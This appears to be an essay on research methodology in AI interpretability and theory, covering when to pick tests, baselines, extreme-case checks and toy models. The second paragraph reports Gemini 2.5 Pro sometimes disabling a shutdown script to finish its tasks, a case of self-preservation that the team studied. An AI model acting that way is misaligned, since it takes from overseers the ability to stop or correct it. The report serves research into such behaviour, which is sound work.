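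Researchers disagree about when in a project to choose the test. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful at the end but not very helpful before then. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a direction that seemed to represent the model's assistant character, which gave them something definite to test. Nanda's team thinks this approach works for Lindsey's group because the group has early access to new models and very good taste, and advises most people to set a time limit. With either approach, researchers can still make predictions in advance, as long as the final test uses data they did not explore.

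The DeepMind team tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea works, and starts with the method that takes the least work. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between finishing its math problems and allowing the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to study its activations.

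A theorist can sometimes reject a formula without running an experiment. *thoughts on learning mechanics* recommends checking what a formula implies in extreme cases. For example, a formula for air resistance should make a very dense object fall as if there were no air. The same check shows that Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law has no floor on the loss, but it doesn't show where the law would fail. A theorist also has to judge which extremes matter.

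The DeepMind team considers simple baselines crucial when a researcher proposes a new method, because they often outperform complicated methods. The team is less strict about baselines when the aim is to understand something. That seems too lenient, because a correct prediction also needs to be compared with a baseline.

Simon and colleagues advise researchers to experiment often and to value simple, useful ideas over difficult theorems, even though conference reviewers may prefer the theorems. Other people can build on a result only if they understand it. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi had also asked for simple experiments and theorems. He thought the field's problem was how it taught its insights, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help.

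Researchers disagree most sharply about how soon to move from a toy model to a real one. Nanda's team holds work on toy models, and even on small language models like GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to leading ones. Simon and colleagues expect that getting from simple systems to large language models will take considerable time, and think that solvable systems show researchers what to look for along the way. The gradient descent account of in-context learning is a reason to test early, since it matched small networks almost perfectly but did badly on LLaMA-7B. But a strict rule against toy models would have excluded the five-feature network that led researchers to look for superposition in Claude.
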